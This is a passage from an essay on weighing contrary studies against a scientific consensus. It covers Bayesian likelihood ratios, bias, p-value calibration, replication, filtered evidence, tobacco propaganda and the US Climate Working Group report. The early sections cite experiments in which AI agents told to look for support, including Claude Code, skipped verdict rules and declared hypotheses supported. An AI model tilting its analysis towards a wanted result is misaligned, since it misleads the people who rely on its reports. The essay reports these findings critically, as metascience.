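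If human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and among statistically significant results it was 40%. Miao and colleagues think this suggests substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but the agents' analyses are an imperfect standard for judging human ones. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents study stock-market data and found that the agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. If the same is true for immigration, some ordinary human analyses will look extreme.

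A low m-value doesn't mean that a result is wrong either. If most analysts overlook an important source of bias and one corrects for it, her result will be unusual because it is better. Readers can learn from the m-value that a conclusion depends on an uncommon choice, but they then have to ask whether there was a good reason for that choice.

### What does passing peer review tell a reader?

Passing peer review is weak evidence that an analysis wasn't chosen for its result, because reviewers check whether an analysis is acceptable, and one chosen for its result can be. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of analyses that weren't chosen for their results and 86% of those that were. If a reader thought it equally likely that a contrary paper's analysis was or wasn't chosen this way, learning that it had passed review would raise the probability that it wasn't from 50% to only 51%. Review still provides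 some protection against plain mistakes.

Reviewers do better when they can see the search. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that read the complete record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected more than half the runs by agents with instructions to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. The reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues saw only a summary of the final analysis, which is closer to what a journal's referees usually get. (A referee can ask for additional analyses, but the authors often choose which ones to show.)

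The same is true of papers that support the consensus. Gao and Xiao tested ten published management-journal papers against alternative analyses that an AI agent had judged valid before seeing any results. In nine of the ten papers, most alternatives kept the direction of the main result, but in eight of the ten, fewer than half kept it statistically significant. Five of the papers contained a claim that a result was robust when their own data showed otherwise.

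Having many supporting papers doesn't solve the problem if their authors share an expectation or copy one another. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents, written AI peer review barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced the spread, largely because the agents imitated those reports.

A large enough effect protects a consensus from this, because reasonable choices of analysis can't reverse it. For example, fitting joined rather than separate trend lines greatly changes the estimate of how much warming has accelerated, but hardly affects the conclusion that the world is warming.

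### Specification curves and preregistration

To make a specification curve, researchers list the defensible options for each decision, run the valid combinations, and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. A grid beneath the plot marks the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see which choices matter. In Miao and colleagues' curve for immigration, 71% of the 4,392 estimates were negative, and the choices alone predicted the sign of an estimate quite accurately. A reader who found a paper with a positive estimate could then check whether it had used flows.

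The 71% is not the probability that immigration reduces support for welfare, because someone could raise it by adding dozens of near-copies of a negative analysis, and one well-designed analysis may deserve more weight than a hundred poor ones. This is why Gao and Xiao had one agent list the options and a separate agent reject invalid ones before either knew the results. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, warns that nuance can get lost at this point because it is often unclear what to conclude from hundreds of estimates. But labor and expense are no longer much of a reason to leave the curve out. A human study with 164 finance teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work, whereas Gao and Xiao's method costs tens of dollars per paper.

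Preregistration limits the choices by having researchers publish a dated plan before they see the data. The plan specifies which cases they will include, what they will adjust for and which test they will run. If they follow it, the data can't influence those decisions. The plan should also specify what result would count as support. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for support, 12 of its 20 plans contained no rule for reaching a verdict, and it declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of those 12 runs.

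A vague preregistration leaves researchers much of their flexibility, especially in preparing the data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce about 58% of the articles from the final datasets but 28% from the raw data, because they often couldn't reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude. A preregistered analysis may also be an unusual one, so a specification curve can still be useful.

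Preregistration works best for experiments and other new data. For contrary papers that reanalyse familiar records, such as global temperatures, a specification curve is usually more useful.

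## How far should one contrary study move belief?

Suppose a contrary study followed a preregistered plan and found a statistically significant result. A reader who trusted the consensus can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less to trust it now. She multiplies her prior odds that the consensus is right by the likelihood ratio for the study's result.

Suppose experts agree that a food additive has no effect on blood pressure, and a reader is 95% sure they are right, based on what she knows about how they reached agreement. The rival view, that the additive raises blood pressure by a stated amount, starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A study with 80% power then finds a significant effect. This result has an 80% chance of occurring if the rival view is true and a 5% chance if the consensus is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Multiplying the odds by 16 gives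 16 to 19, which raises the probability of the rival view from 5% to about 46%.

That is a big change for one study, though the consensus is still slightly more likely to be right. According to Pauker (2005) in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, such a study would bring a claim with prior odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%, to even odds. He also points out that a treatment with modest risks can be worth giving for a serious disease even when the probability that it works is well below 50%.

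The ratio of 16 assumes that the reader would have heard about this study whatever it found. Suppose instead that ten teams ran the same test on separate data, and the reader heard only about the strongest result. If the rival view is true, at least one team is almost certain to find a significant effect. If the consensus is true, the chance is still 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the ratio falls to about 2.5.

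| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Rival view, starting at 5% | Rival view, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single planned study was significant | 16 | 46% | 14% |
| The best of ten independent studies was significant | 2.5 | 12% | 2.5% |

If she then learns that the other nine teams found nothing significant, the ten results together favour the consensus by about 77,000 to 1, because nine misses in ten would be extraordinary for studies with 80% power. (Ten analyses of the same data overlap, so the best of them will usually be worth something between 2.5 and 16.)

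A contrary study may also fail to find an effect that experts believe in. A study with 80% power has a 95% chance of a non-significant result if there is no effect and a 20% chance if there is one. Such a result is therefore 4.75 times as likely if there is no effect, which raises the probability of no effect from 5% to 20%. With 50% power, that probability rises only to about 9%.

### What if the study is biased?

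Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added bias to this calculation. His term u is the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as one anyway, for example because they dropped inconvenient patients or changed the outcome they measured. If R is the prior odds, α the significance threshold and 1 − β the power, the probability that a significant finding is true is

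[(1 − β)R + uβR] ÷ [R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR].

Pauker rewrote this as the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

[1 − β(1 − u)] ÷ [α(1 − u) + u].

Suppose bias turns a fraction u of the additive study's would-be null results into reported effects, and u is 10%. If the rival view is true, the study would report an effect 80% of the time without bias, and bias adds a tenth of the remaining 20%, making 82%. If the consensus is true, the study reports an effect 14.5% of the time, which is 5% plus a tenth of the other 95%. The ratio is therefore 5.7 instead of 16, and the probability of the rival view rises from 5% to 23%. With u at 30%, it rises to only 12%, so this much bias weakens the evidence about as much as hearing only about the best of ten studies.

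Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and no bias, a variant that just reaches significance has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being a real cause. With bias (u) at 10%, the chance falls to 4.4 in 10,000. If ten teams search and at least one finds a link, he puts the chance at 1.5 in 10,000, but his formula, which is the best-of-ten calculation above, gives 2.5 in 10,000.

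Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that the bias term, u, largely assumes the conclusion. It limits a study's likelihood ratio to 1 ÷ u, however large and precise the study is. With 10% bias, a single study could raise the probability of the rival view from 5% to at most 34%. They also disputed Ioannidis's claim that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields where many teams compete, arguing that more teams increase the number of false findings but not their share of all findings.

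In a reply with the same title, Ioannidis (2007) treated the ceiling as a useful feature of his model and denied claiming that no study could be convincing. In his examples, the chance that a finding is true ranges from 0.1% to 85%.

It makes sense to cap how far one study can move belief, since more data of the same kind can't remove a systematic error. But the 10% figure is an assumption, and it should be lower for a preregistered trial than for an exploratory search. Goodman and Greenland's point about hot fields also shows when the best-of-ten discount applies. The number of other teams working on the question matters a lot if the reader heard about a study because its result was significant, but not if she chose the study before knowing its result.

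### Why p = 0.05 is weaker evidence than "p below 0.05"

A likelihood ratio of 16 is right for someone who knows only that the result was significant. Papers usually report the p-value too, which can change the ratio considerably. Suppose 1,000 teams run the additive study in a world where the rival view is true, and another 1,000 run it in a world where the consensus is true.

| p-value | Studies if the rival view is true | Studies if the consensus is true | Likelihood ratio |
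|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 312 | 1 | 312 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 277 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 184 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 27 | 10 | 2.7 |
| All significant results | 800 | 50 | 16 |

The figure of 16 mixes very strong results with very weak ones. Good studies of a real effect tend to produce p-values far below 0.05, so a p-value just under 0.05 is almost as unexpected under the rival view as under the consensus. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, call it "an egregious mistake" to replace p = 0.049 with the statement that p was below 0.05.

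They also give a limit that requires only the p-value. For p below about 0.37, the likelihood ratio in favour of an effect is at most

1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.05, this is 1 ÷ (2.718 × 0.05 × 3.00), or about 2.5.

| p-value | Largest likelihood ratio | Rival view, starting at 5% | Rival view, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | at most 11% | at most 2.4% |
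| 0.01 | 8 | at most 30% | at most 7% |
| 0.005 | 14 | at most 42% | at most 12% |
| 0.001 | 53 | at most 74% | at most 35% |

The limit holds if we assume a reasonable spread of possible effect sizes. Picking the one size that best fits the data can give slightly more, up to 3.7 to 1 for p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Other sizes give much less. In a study with 98% power, a p-value in that range is about twice as likely if the consensus is true as if the rival view is, so a barely significant result from such a high-powered study is evidence for the consensus. The limit is also meant for disputes about whether an effect is zero or close to it. If the question is which of two treatments is better, and nobody expects them to be equal, p-values are much less misleading.

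Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, apply this reasoning to an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand. The trial combined two vaccines that had each failed alone, so many scientists doubted that it would work. Of 8,197 people who received the combination, 51 caught HIV, compared with 74 of 8,198 who received a placebo. The one-sided p-value was 0.02, which many people would misread as odds of 50 to 1 that the vaccine worked. With 45% power and a 0.05 threshold, knowing only that the result was significant would have multiplied the odds that the vaccine worked by 9. The actual data multiplied them by about 4, given the range of effects that the trial's planners had considered plausible, and no other range would have multiplied them by more than 8.4. Using the factor of 4, a doctor who had given the vaccine a 5% chance of working should have raised that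 to about 17%.

The same p-value can be even weaker evidence of an effect when the sample is large. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) revives an approximation from the 1930s by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. For p below 0.10, the likelihood ratio in favour of no effect is about 3p√n, where n is the effective sample size. With p = 0.05 and 100 subjects, the data favour no effect by 1.5 to 1. With 10,000 subjects, they favour it by 15 to 1. A result that only just reaches significance in a study that large implies a tiny effect, and zero fits the data better than most of the effect sizes allowed under the alternative hypothesis.

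The approximation assumes that the rival view spreads probability across a wide range of effect sizes. The result would support that view more strongly if its proponents had predicted a tiny effect in advance, so challengers who want a result to count fully should say beforehand how large they expect the effect to be.

*Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this formula to 71,126 results from a US registry of clinical trials. Of the 30,790 results significant at the 0.05 level, 35.5% favoured an effect by less than 3 to 1, and 4,088 (13%) favoured no effect. These figures depend on the same assumption about effect sizes, but they suggest that significant results often provide only weak evidence, even in medicine's most formal studies.

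### How often do significant findings survive replication?

If these calculations are roughly right, many significant findings should fail when researchers repeat the study with different data. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested this with 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications had over 99% power to detect an effect as large as the original. The replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 151 claims (55%), no significant effect for 98, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 24. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

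Part of that fall was predictable, because Tyner and colleagues chose only claims with positive results, and some of those results were partly due to chance. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the two studies may differ in some way that matters. A successful replication can also repeat the original's design flaws.

The success rate fits the calculations above, but we can't tell from it which likelihood ratio is right. If replication were a perfect test of truth, we would expect a 55% success rate from a ratio of 16 if about 7% of the claims originally tested were true, or from a ratio of 2.5 if about a third were.

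The 55% figure is also not the chance that a contrary finding is right, because Tyner and colleagues didn't select claims for contradicting experts. Experts probably already found many of the claims plausible, and less plausible claims should replicate less often. The sample also left out null results, so it provides no information about papers that challenge a consensus by finding nothing. The Center for Open Science reports that people forecast replication results in the same research programme with 76% to 78% success, which is some evidence that plausibility matters, although the forecasters may also have relied on sample sizes and p-values.

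Genetics offers a closer comparison, because a given gene variant is unlikely to affect a given disease. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a review of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases, each studied at least three times, in which only six links replicated consistently.

Geneticists then used the same arithmetic to set a stricter threshold. According to Bayarri and colleagues, a British-led consortium assumed in 2007 that the prior odds of a real link were 1 to 100,000 and that its power to detect one was 50%. It wanted final odds of 10 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of a million and therefore a threshold of 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000005. The consortium reported 21 links that met this threshold, and almost all have since replicated. This is good evidence that the calculation works and that a field with low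 priors can still make surprising discoveries, though it needs much stronger results than p = 0.05.

### What if the dispute is about size?

The discussion so far has treated one view as true and the other as false. Ioannidis's model also sorts hypotheses into true and false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out. But many contrary papers disagree with an assessment about how large something is. Instead of choosing between the two estimates, a reader can then average them, giving more weight to the more precise one.

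The standard method weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Take climate sensitivity, for which the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C and its very likely range is 2°C to 5°C. The range is lopsided, but a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6°C matches its lower half fairly well. Suppose a new study, which the IPCC has not considered, estimates 1.8°C with a standard error of 1.2°C. The study is half as precise, so it gets a quarter of the weight:

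(4 × 3.0 + 1 × 1.8) ÷ 5 = 2.76°C.

A new study puts climate sensitivity 40% below the IPCC's figure, but its 95% interval runs from −0.6°C to 4.2°C, which includes the IPCC's estimate. The study should lower a reader's estimate by about a quarter of a degree and raise the probability that sensitivity is below 2°C from about 5% to 8%. A headline could truthfully report the 40% difference, and a reader who asks which figure is right may wrongly feel that she has to abandon the IPCC's figure for the study's.

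This averaging can go badly wrong if a paper understates its uncertainty. If the same study reported a standard error of 0.2°C, it would get nine times the weight of the IPCC's estimate, and the average would drop to 1.92°C. But published standard errors often cover only sampling error. If the reader thinks the study's method could easily be off by 1°C, she should combine the two errors as √(0.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.02°C, and the average becomes 2.69°C. She should therefore examine the method behind a very precise contrary estimate before averaging it with others.

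### How should a reader count several studies?

Two independent studies with a likelihood ratio of 16 each have a combined ratio of 256, enough to raise the probability of the rival view from 5% to 93%. If each has a 10% bias, and the biases are unrelated, the combined ratio is about 32 and the probability rises to 63%. Replication by people with different data and methods is therefore strong evidence, and when the rival view is true, it can overcome the limit that bias puts on how far any one study can move belief.

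Studies that share data or a method provide much less evidence together than independent studies do. For each additional paper, the reader should ask how likely its result was under each view, *given the papers she has already counted*. Suppose a second team reanalyses the first team's data in nearly the same way. Its chance of agreeing with the first team might be 95% if the rival view is true and 90% if the consensus is true. The second paper's ratio is only 1.06, and the combined ratio for the two papers is about 17.

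A possible shared flaw limits how much several contrary studies can count together against a consensus. Five independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, would have a combined ratio of over a million to one. But if there was a 10% chance that a faulty instrument would make all five contradict a true consensus, their combined ratio can't be more than about 10 to 1.

For estimates of size, there is a simple formula. If k studies are equally precise and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth as much as

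k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent studies. Suppose five papers all estimate climate sensitivity at 1.8°C with a standard error of 1.2°C.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent studies | New best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.33°C |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.65°C |
| 1 | 1 | 2.76°C |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand such papers would provide less evidence than two independent ones. Readers rarely know the correlation, but they can group papers by dataset and method and count each group roughly once. Tyner and colleagues had a similar problem because some of the papers they studied contributed several claims. They reported a success rate of 55% when they counted every claim separately and 49% when they counted every paper once.

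A reader who lowers an assessment's confidence because of contrary papers it has already weighed counts those papers twice. Suppose the assessors would have been 99% sure of a conclusion, but contrary papers with a combined likelihood ratio of 5 against it brought them down to about 95%. If a reader starts from 95% and applies the same ratio again, she ends up at 79%, even though she has no new evidence.

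If she thinks that the assessors gave the papers too little weight and that the ratio should have been 10, she should apply only the difference, a factor of 2, which takes her from 95% to about 91%. If a paper that appeared after the assessment's cut-off date reanalyses data the assessors had already considered, much of its evidence is not new.

Tyner and colleagues show how much reusing evidence can affect the replication success rate. About 75% of papers passed when the team pooled each replication with the original study, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. This was the highest rate among their 13 measures of success.

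### May someone who knows the consensus is right ignore contrary evidence?

A confident reader might wonder why a contrary study should move her belief at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces this problem to a lecture that the philosopher Saul Kripke gave at Cambridge in 1972. If I know that something is true, I also know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. Both steps look reasonable, but together they imply that once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

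The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who put the argument into print in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A woman may know that her car is in the car park, but if a reliable colleague reports seeing it towed, she no longer knows it is there. She therefore no longer knows that his report is misleading, so she can't dismiss it on those grounds.

Kripke saw that a dogmatist could act before she sees any contrary evidence. Salow (2024) explains in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that Harman's reply gives her no reason to look at that evidence. While she still knows the truth, she could refuse to open a book that argues against her view, or even take a pill that stops her from changing her mind.

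One answer is that people can know things that still have a small chance of being false, and should take that chance into account when making decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. In the additive example, before the reader sees the study's result, there is about a 9% chance that it will be significant and raise her probability for the rival view from 5% to 46%, and a 91% chance that it won't be and will lower it to about 1%. The average is still 5%, so she has no reason to expect the study to move her in either direction on average. But her probability will probably end up closer to the right answer, which is 100% if the rival view is true and 0% if it is false. The expected squared distance between the two falls from 0.048 to 0.032.

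Salow thinks this answer takes on more philosophical commitments than it needs. Suppose a football fan reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won. Normally he also believes the *Guardian* will report a win, so he has no reason to avoid it. If he thinks the *Guardian* might well report a defeat, it's doubtful that he fully believes the *Times*. For any case where he does both, Salow rejects the principle that one should avoid evidence whenever avoiding it can't do harm and might do good. Salow would have the fan ask which choice is better if the choice makes a difference. If reading the *Guardian* would change the fan's mind, it must contain strong evidence that Arsenal didn't win, and on that supposition he may no longer be entitled to think he is better off not reading it.

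Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, attacks the first step of Kripke's argument instead. A student can know from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow without being able to know that all possible evidence against it is misleading. She realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she would have no good grounds for dismissing it. This seems right to me as a description of how people know most things, including what they know from experts.​

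Weak evidence is harder for Harman's reply to handle, because it may not destroy knowledge. Simpson discusses an objection of this kind by the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. If a person still knows that the consensus is right after reading a weak contrary study, she apparently still knows that the study is misleading, so it is unclear why she should become even slightly less confident. A coin example shows why she should. Suppose one coin in 1,000 has two heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads five times in a row. The chance that it has two heads rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Most people would still call it an ordinary coin, and they would be right 97% of the time, but they should now be more suspicious of a sixth head.

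Scientists sometimes have good reason to discount contrary data. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using droplets, he set aside many measurements that were far from the plausible range, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1923. The philosopher Rachel Fraser thinks it is viciously circular to use a theory to clean up the data that support it. A defender could reply that the good measurements gave Millikan real grounds for judging the others faulty, much as a completed jigsaw lets you tell that stray pieces came from another box. Both can be partly right if scientists give doubtful measurements little weight but still report them, so that others can check whether any pattern in them is meaningful.

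Good's proof leaves out the time that reading takes, and nobody can study every contrary paper. A reader may reasonably skip one, but skipping it gives her no extra reason to believe the consensus. She also shouldn't round every small update down to zero. A study with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of a rival view raises that view's probability from 1% to only 1.2%. Twenty such independent studies would raise it to 28%, but a reader who dismissed each one would still be at 1%.

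## What changes when someone has picked the contrary studies?

A reader who searches the literature herself knows roughly how many papers she looked through, but if someone sends her five, she doesn't know how many he passed over. That number can change how much the five should count. Writers on reasoning use the term "filtered evidence" for evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a claim.

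Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

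| Speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio for a heads-favouring coin | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| He decided in advance to report tosses 4, 6 and 9 | 8 | 89% |
| He reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| He reports every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the second rule, the report means little, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten tosses 70% of the time. Under the third, the speaker has also revealed that the other seven tosses were tails. The listener therefore has to compare how likely the speaker was to say this if the coin favoured heads with how likely he was to say it if the coin favoured tails. Similarly, someone shown five contrary papers by an advocate has to ask how likely the advocate was to find five if the consensus were right.

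### Five papers out of 20, or out of 2,000

Suppose each study of a question has a 5% chance of contradicting the consensus if the consensus is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. An advocate searches for contrary papers and finds five.

| Papers in the literature | Contrary papers expected if the consensus is right | Chance of at least five if it is right | Likelihood ratio against the consensus |
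|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 10% | about 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

If there are only 20 papers, five contrary ones are a serious problem for the consensus. A reader who gave the rival view a 5% chance should now give it about 94%, unless the five share a flaw. If there are 2,000 papers, the same five should leave the reader at 5%, because the advocate would have had about 100 contrary papers to choose from even if the consensus were right.

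A complete search is different. If someone checked all 2,000 papers and found only five contrary ones, that would be far below the 600 or so expected if the consensus were false. (It would also be far below the 100 expected by chance, so she should wonder what happened to the other 95.)

The random sample by Lynas and colleagues implied that about 120 of 88,125 papers were sceptical of the consensus on the cause of global warming. An advocate could find five of them with a search engine, so sending them shows only that such papers exist.

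He will presumably send his best five, though, so she can learn something from their quality. If the strongest five out of 120 have obvious errors, the rest are probably no better. Filtering distorts evidence that depends on how many studies came out each way, but it doesn't weaken a good argument, such as a demonstration that a satellite was wrongly calibrated, provided the reader or someone she trusts can check it.

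Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome evidence by saying it was filtered. A reader who already knows the best arguments for her own side can't assume that there are others she hasn't seen that would offset an inconvenient fact. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, has much more reason to be suspicious.

### How to mislead people with real studies

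The tobacco industry picked contrary studies as a deliberate strategy. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, recount that in 1953, after doctors showed that cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and decided to use other research to counter such findings. In 1954 the industry's new research committee, led by a prominent geneticist, sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest. The industry also paid for studies and published those that suited it. Some of the work it supported was sound, such as research showing that asbestos causes lung cancer, which helped the industry by giving people something else to blame.

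Weatherall and colleagues built a model to find out whether the strategy could have worked. In it, scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. In each round they try whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with some or all of their colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research and start out doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result. He doesn't invent or alter results, but he passes on only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old.

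In many versions of the model, the scientists became over 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers usually ended up close to the truth.

The arithmetic shows why. Suppose 20 scientists each give ten patients the new treatment, which works 55% of the time. About 26% of their results will make it look worse than the old one, so the propagandist has about five to pass on every round. If a policymaker listens to ten of the scientists, their results multiply her odds that the new treatment is better by about 7 in a typical round, but the propagandist's results divide them by about 24. She would have to listen to 16 of the 20 before the truth gained on her. Part of the trouble is that she counts some results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If she recognised the repeats, listening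 to nine scientists would be enough. (Weatherall and colleagues also ran the model without double counting, and found a weaker propagandist but the same general pattern.)

The paper describes these policymakers as updating rationally on the evidence they have. That is generous, because they treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample. Suppose one of them hears only from him, and in one round he reports three tests in which the new treatment worked for 3 patients out of 10 and two in which it worked for 4. At face value, these results favour the old treatment by about 25 to 1. But if she knows that 20 scientists tested the new treatment and that he reports every bad result, she can infer that it worked for at least 5 patients in each of the other 15 tests. Those 15 favour the new treatment by about 400 to 1, so all 20 together favour it by about 16 to 1. Weatherall and colleagues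 suggest this kind of adjustment as a possible defence, but other work by two of them found that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources leave people permanently polarised.

More research doesn't necessarily help the policymaker, because it can also give the propagandist more misleading results to share. If the field grows from 20 scientists to 50 and the policymaker still listens to ten, the number of misleading results rises from about 5 a round to 13. Larger studies do help, because fewer of them mislead. With 100 patients per study, about 13% of results would be misleading, and with 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand. A propagandist who runs his own studies therefore does best to make them tiny. A single trial with 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that the new treatment is better, but 1,000 trials with one patient each would give him about 450 in which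 the treatment failed, which he could then publish.

Journalists can do some of the same damage without meaning to. In another version, a journalist reported one result from each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen two results chosen at random.

Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't prove that the strategy delayed action on smoking. Smoking was part of the culture, and the companies gave politicians money, so regulation might have been slow anyway. But the model shows that real studies are enough to mislead people when effects are small and the data are noisy. This fits trends in hurricanes far better than the cause of global warming, where the effect is so large that chance alone would hardly ever produce a contrary result, so an advocate who disputes the cause has to rely mostly on papers with mistakes.

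### The Climate Working Group

In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, set up a Climate Working Group of five researchers known for questioning mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They gave a report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. On 29 July the Department of Energy (2025) published a version called *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* and invited comments. The same day, EPA (2025) proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, a 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on vehicle emissions depended on that finding.

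The five authors accept that people are adding carbon dioxide to the air and that this warms the climate. They dispute how much harm the warming does and whether policy can help. According to the Department of Energy's summary, they conclude that warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, that aggressive emissions cuts could therefore do more harm than good, and that US policy will have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate, and only after long delays. They add that extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, which has made the planet greener and farms more productive.

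The claim about US policy is probably the strongest part of the case, because the arithmetic is hard to dispute. EPA later estimated that even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be only about 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than otherwise. The agency compared this with the 0.14°C by which global temperature varied between 2016 and 2025. But a change too small to detect in a noisy record can still do harm in proportion to its size. The same argument would also excuse nearly every source of emissions taken separately, although together they cause the warming.

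In their preface, the authors say they concentrated on topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. That is a reasonable aim, and a reader who knew only the official assessments could learn something from the result. But it is also a selection rule, and five capable people following it could fill a long report whether or not the assessments were sound, so the report's length is no evidence against the assessments.

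More than 85 scientists and other experts responded in a 459-page review that the report was biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Those reviewers had volunteered to criticise it, so the length of their review doesn't prove much either. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a broader, 135-page assessment. They concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009, Guillén and Chemnick report in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (2026).

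### Three disputed uses of evidence

Some of the report's critics were scientists whose work it cited. Zeke Hausfather complained to *Wired* about its use of a chart from a 2019 paper he had written with three colleagues on old climate models. The Climate Working Group used the chart to show that early modellers had consistently expected more carbon dioxide in the air than there turned out to be. This was true, and it was fair to say so in a discussion of emissions forecasts. But the chart came from the paper's supplementary material, and the main finding was that the models had predicted temperature well. Of 17 past projections, 10 matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once Hausfather and his colleagues corrected for differences between the expected and actual influences on the climate, such as carbon dioxide. A reader who saw only the chart could easily conclude that the models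 had exaggerated how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, though for the most part they hadn't.

Joy Ward, a plant scientist whose research the group also cited, told *Wired* that she ran her experiments under tightly controlled conditions. Outdoors, plants that get more carbon dioxide may also face more heat and drought. The group's claim that carbon dioxide directly helps plants grow is correct, and IPCC authors accept it. But farmers need to know the net effect, which laboratory studies that change only the carbon dioxide can't measure.

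The third dispute concerns the group's statement that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend. For some kinds, such as the number of hurricanes, this is close to the IPCC's view. But the United States covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface, and extreme events are rare, so a test on American records alone has little power to detect a trend. If there is a worldwide trend in major storms, which the IPCC rates likely, a century of American landfalls could easily fail to show it. The group can fairly reply that its subject was the US climate. That justifies looking at American data, but failing to find a trend with such a weak test isn't evidence that nothing has changed.

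In each case the evidence was real and the group's narrow claim was defensible, but the problem was what the group had left out. When *Wired* asked for a response, the Department of Energy said that it and the group would engage with substantive comments after the comment period. The government dissolved the group in early September, at about the time the period ended. A department spokesman later told the Los Angeles Times that activists had tried to silence scientists for pointing out that climate science is "far from settled". That doesn't answer the objections about the chart and the plants.

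### The court ruling and the repeal

Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued in August 2025. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership, meet in public and keep open records. The Climate Working Group had met in secret at least 18 times. The government didn't contest the violations and argued only that the case had become pointless because the group no longer existed, according to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*.

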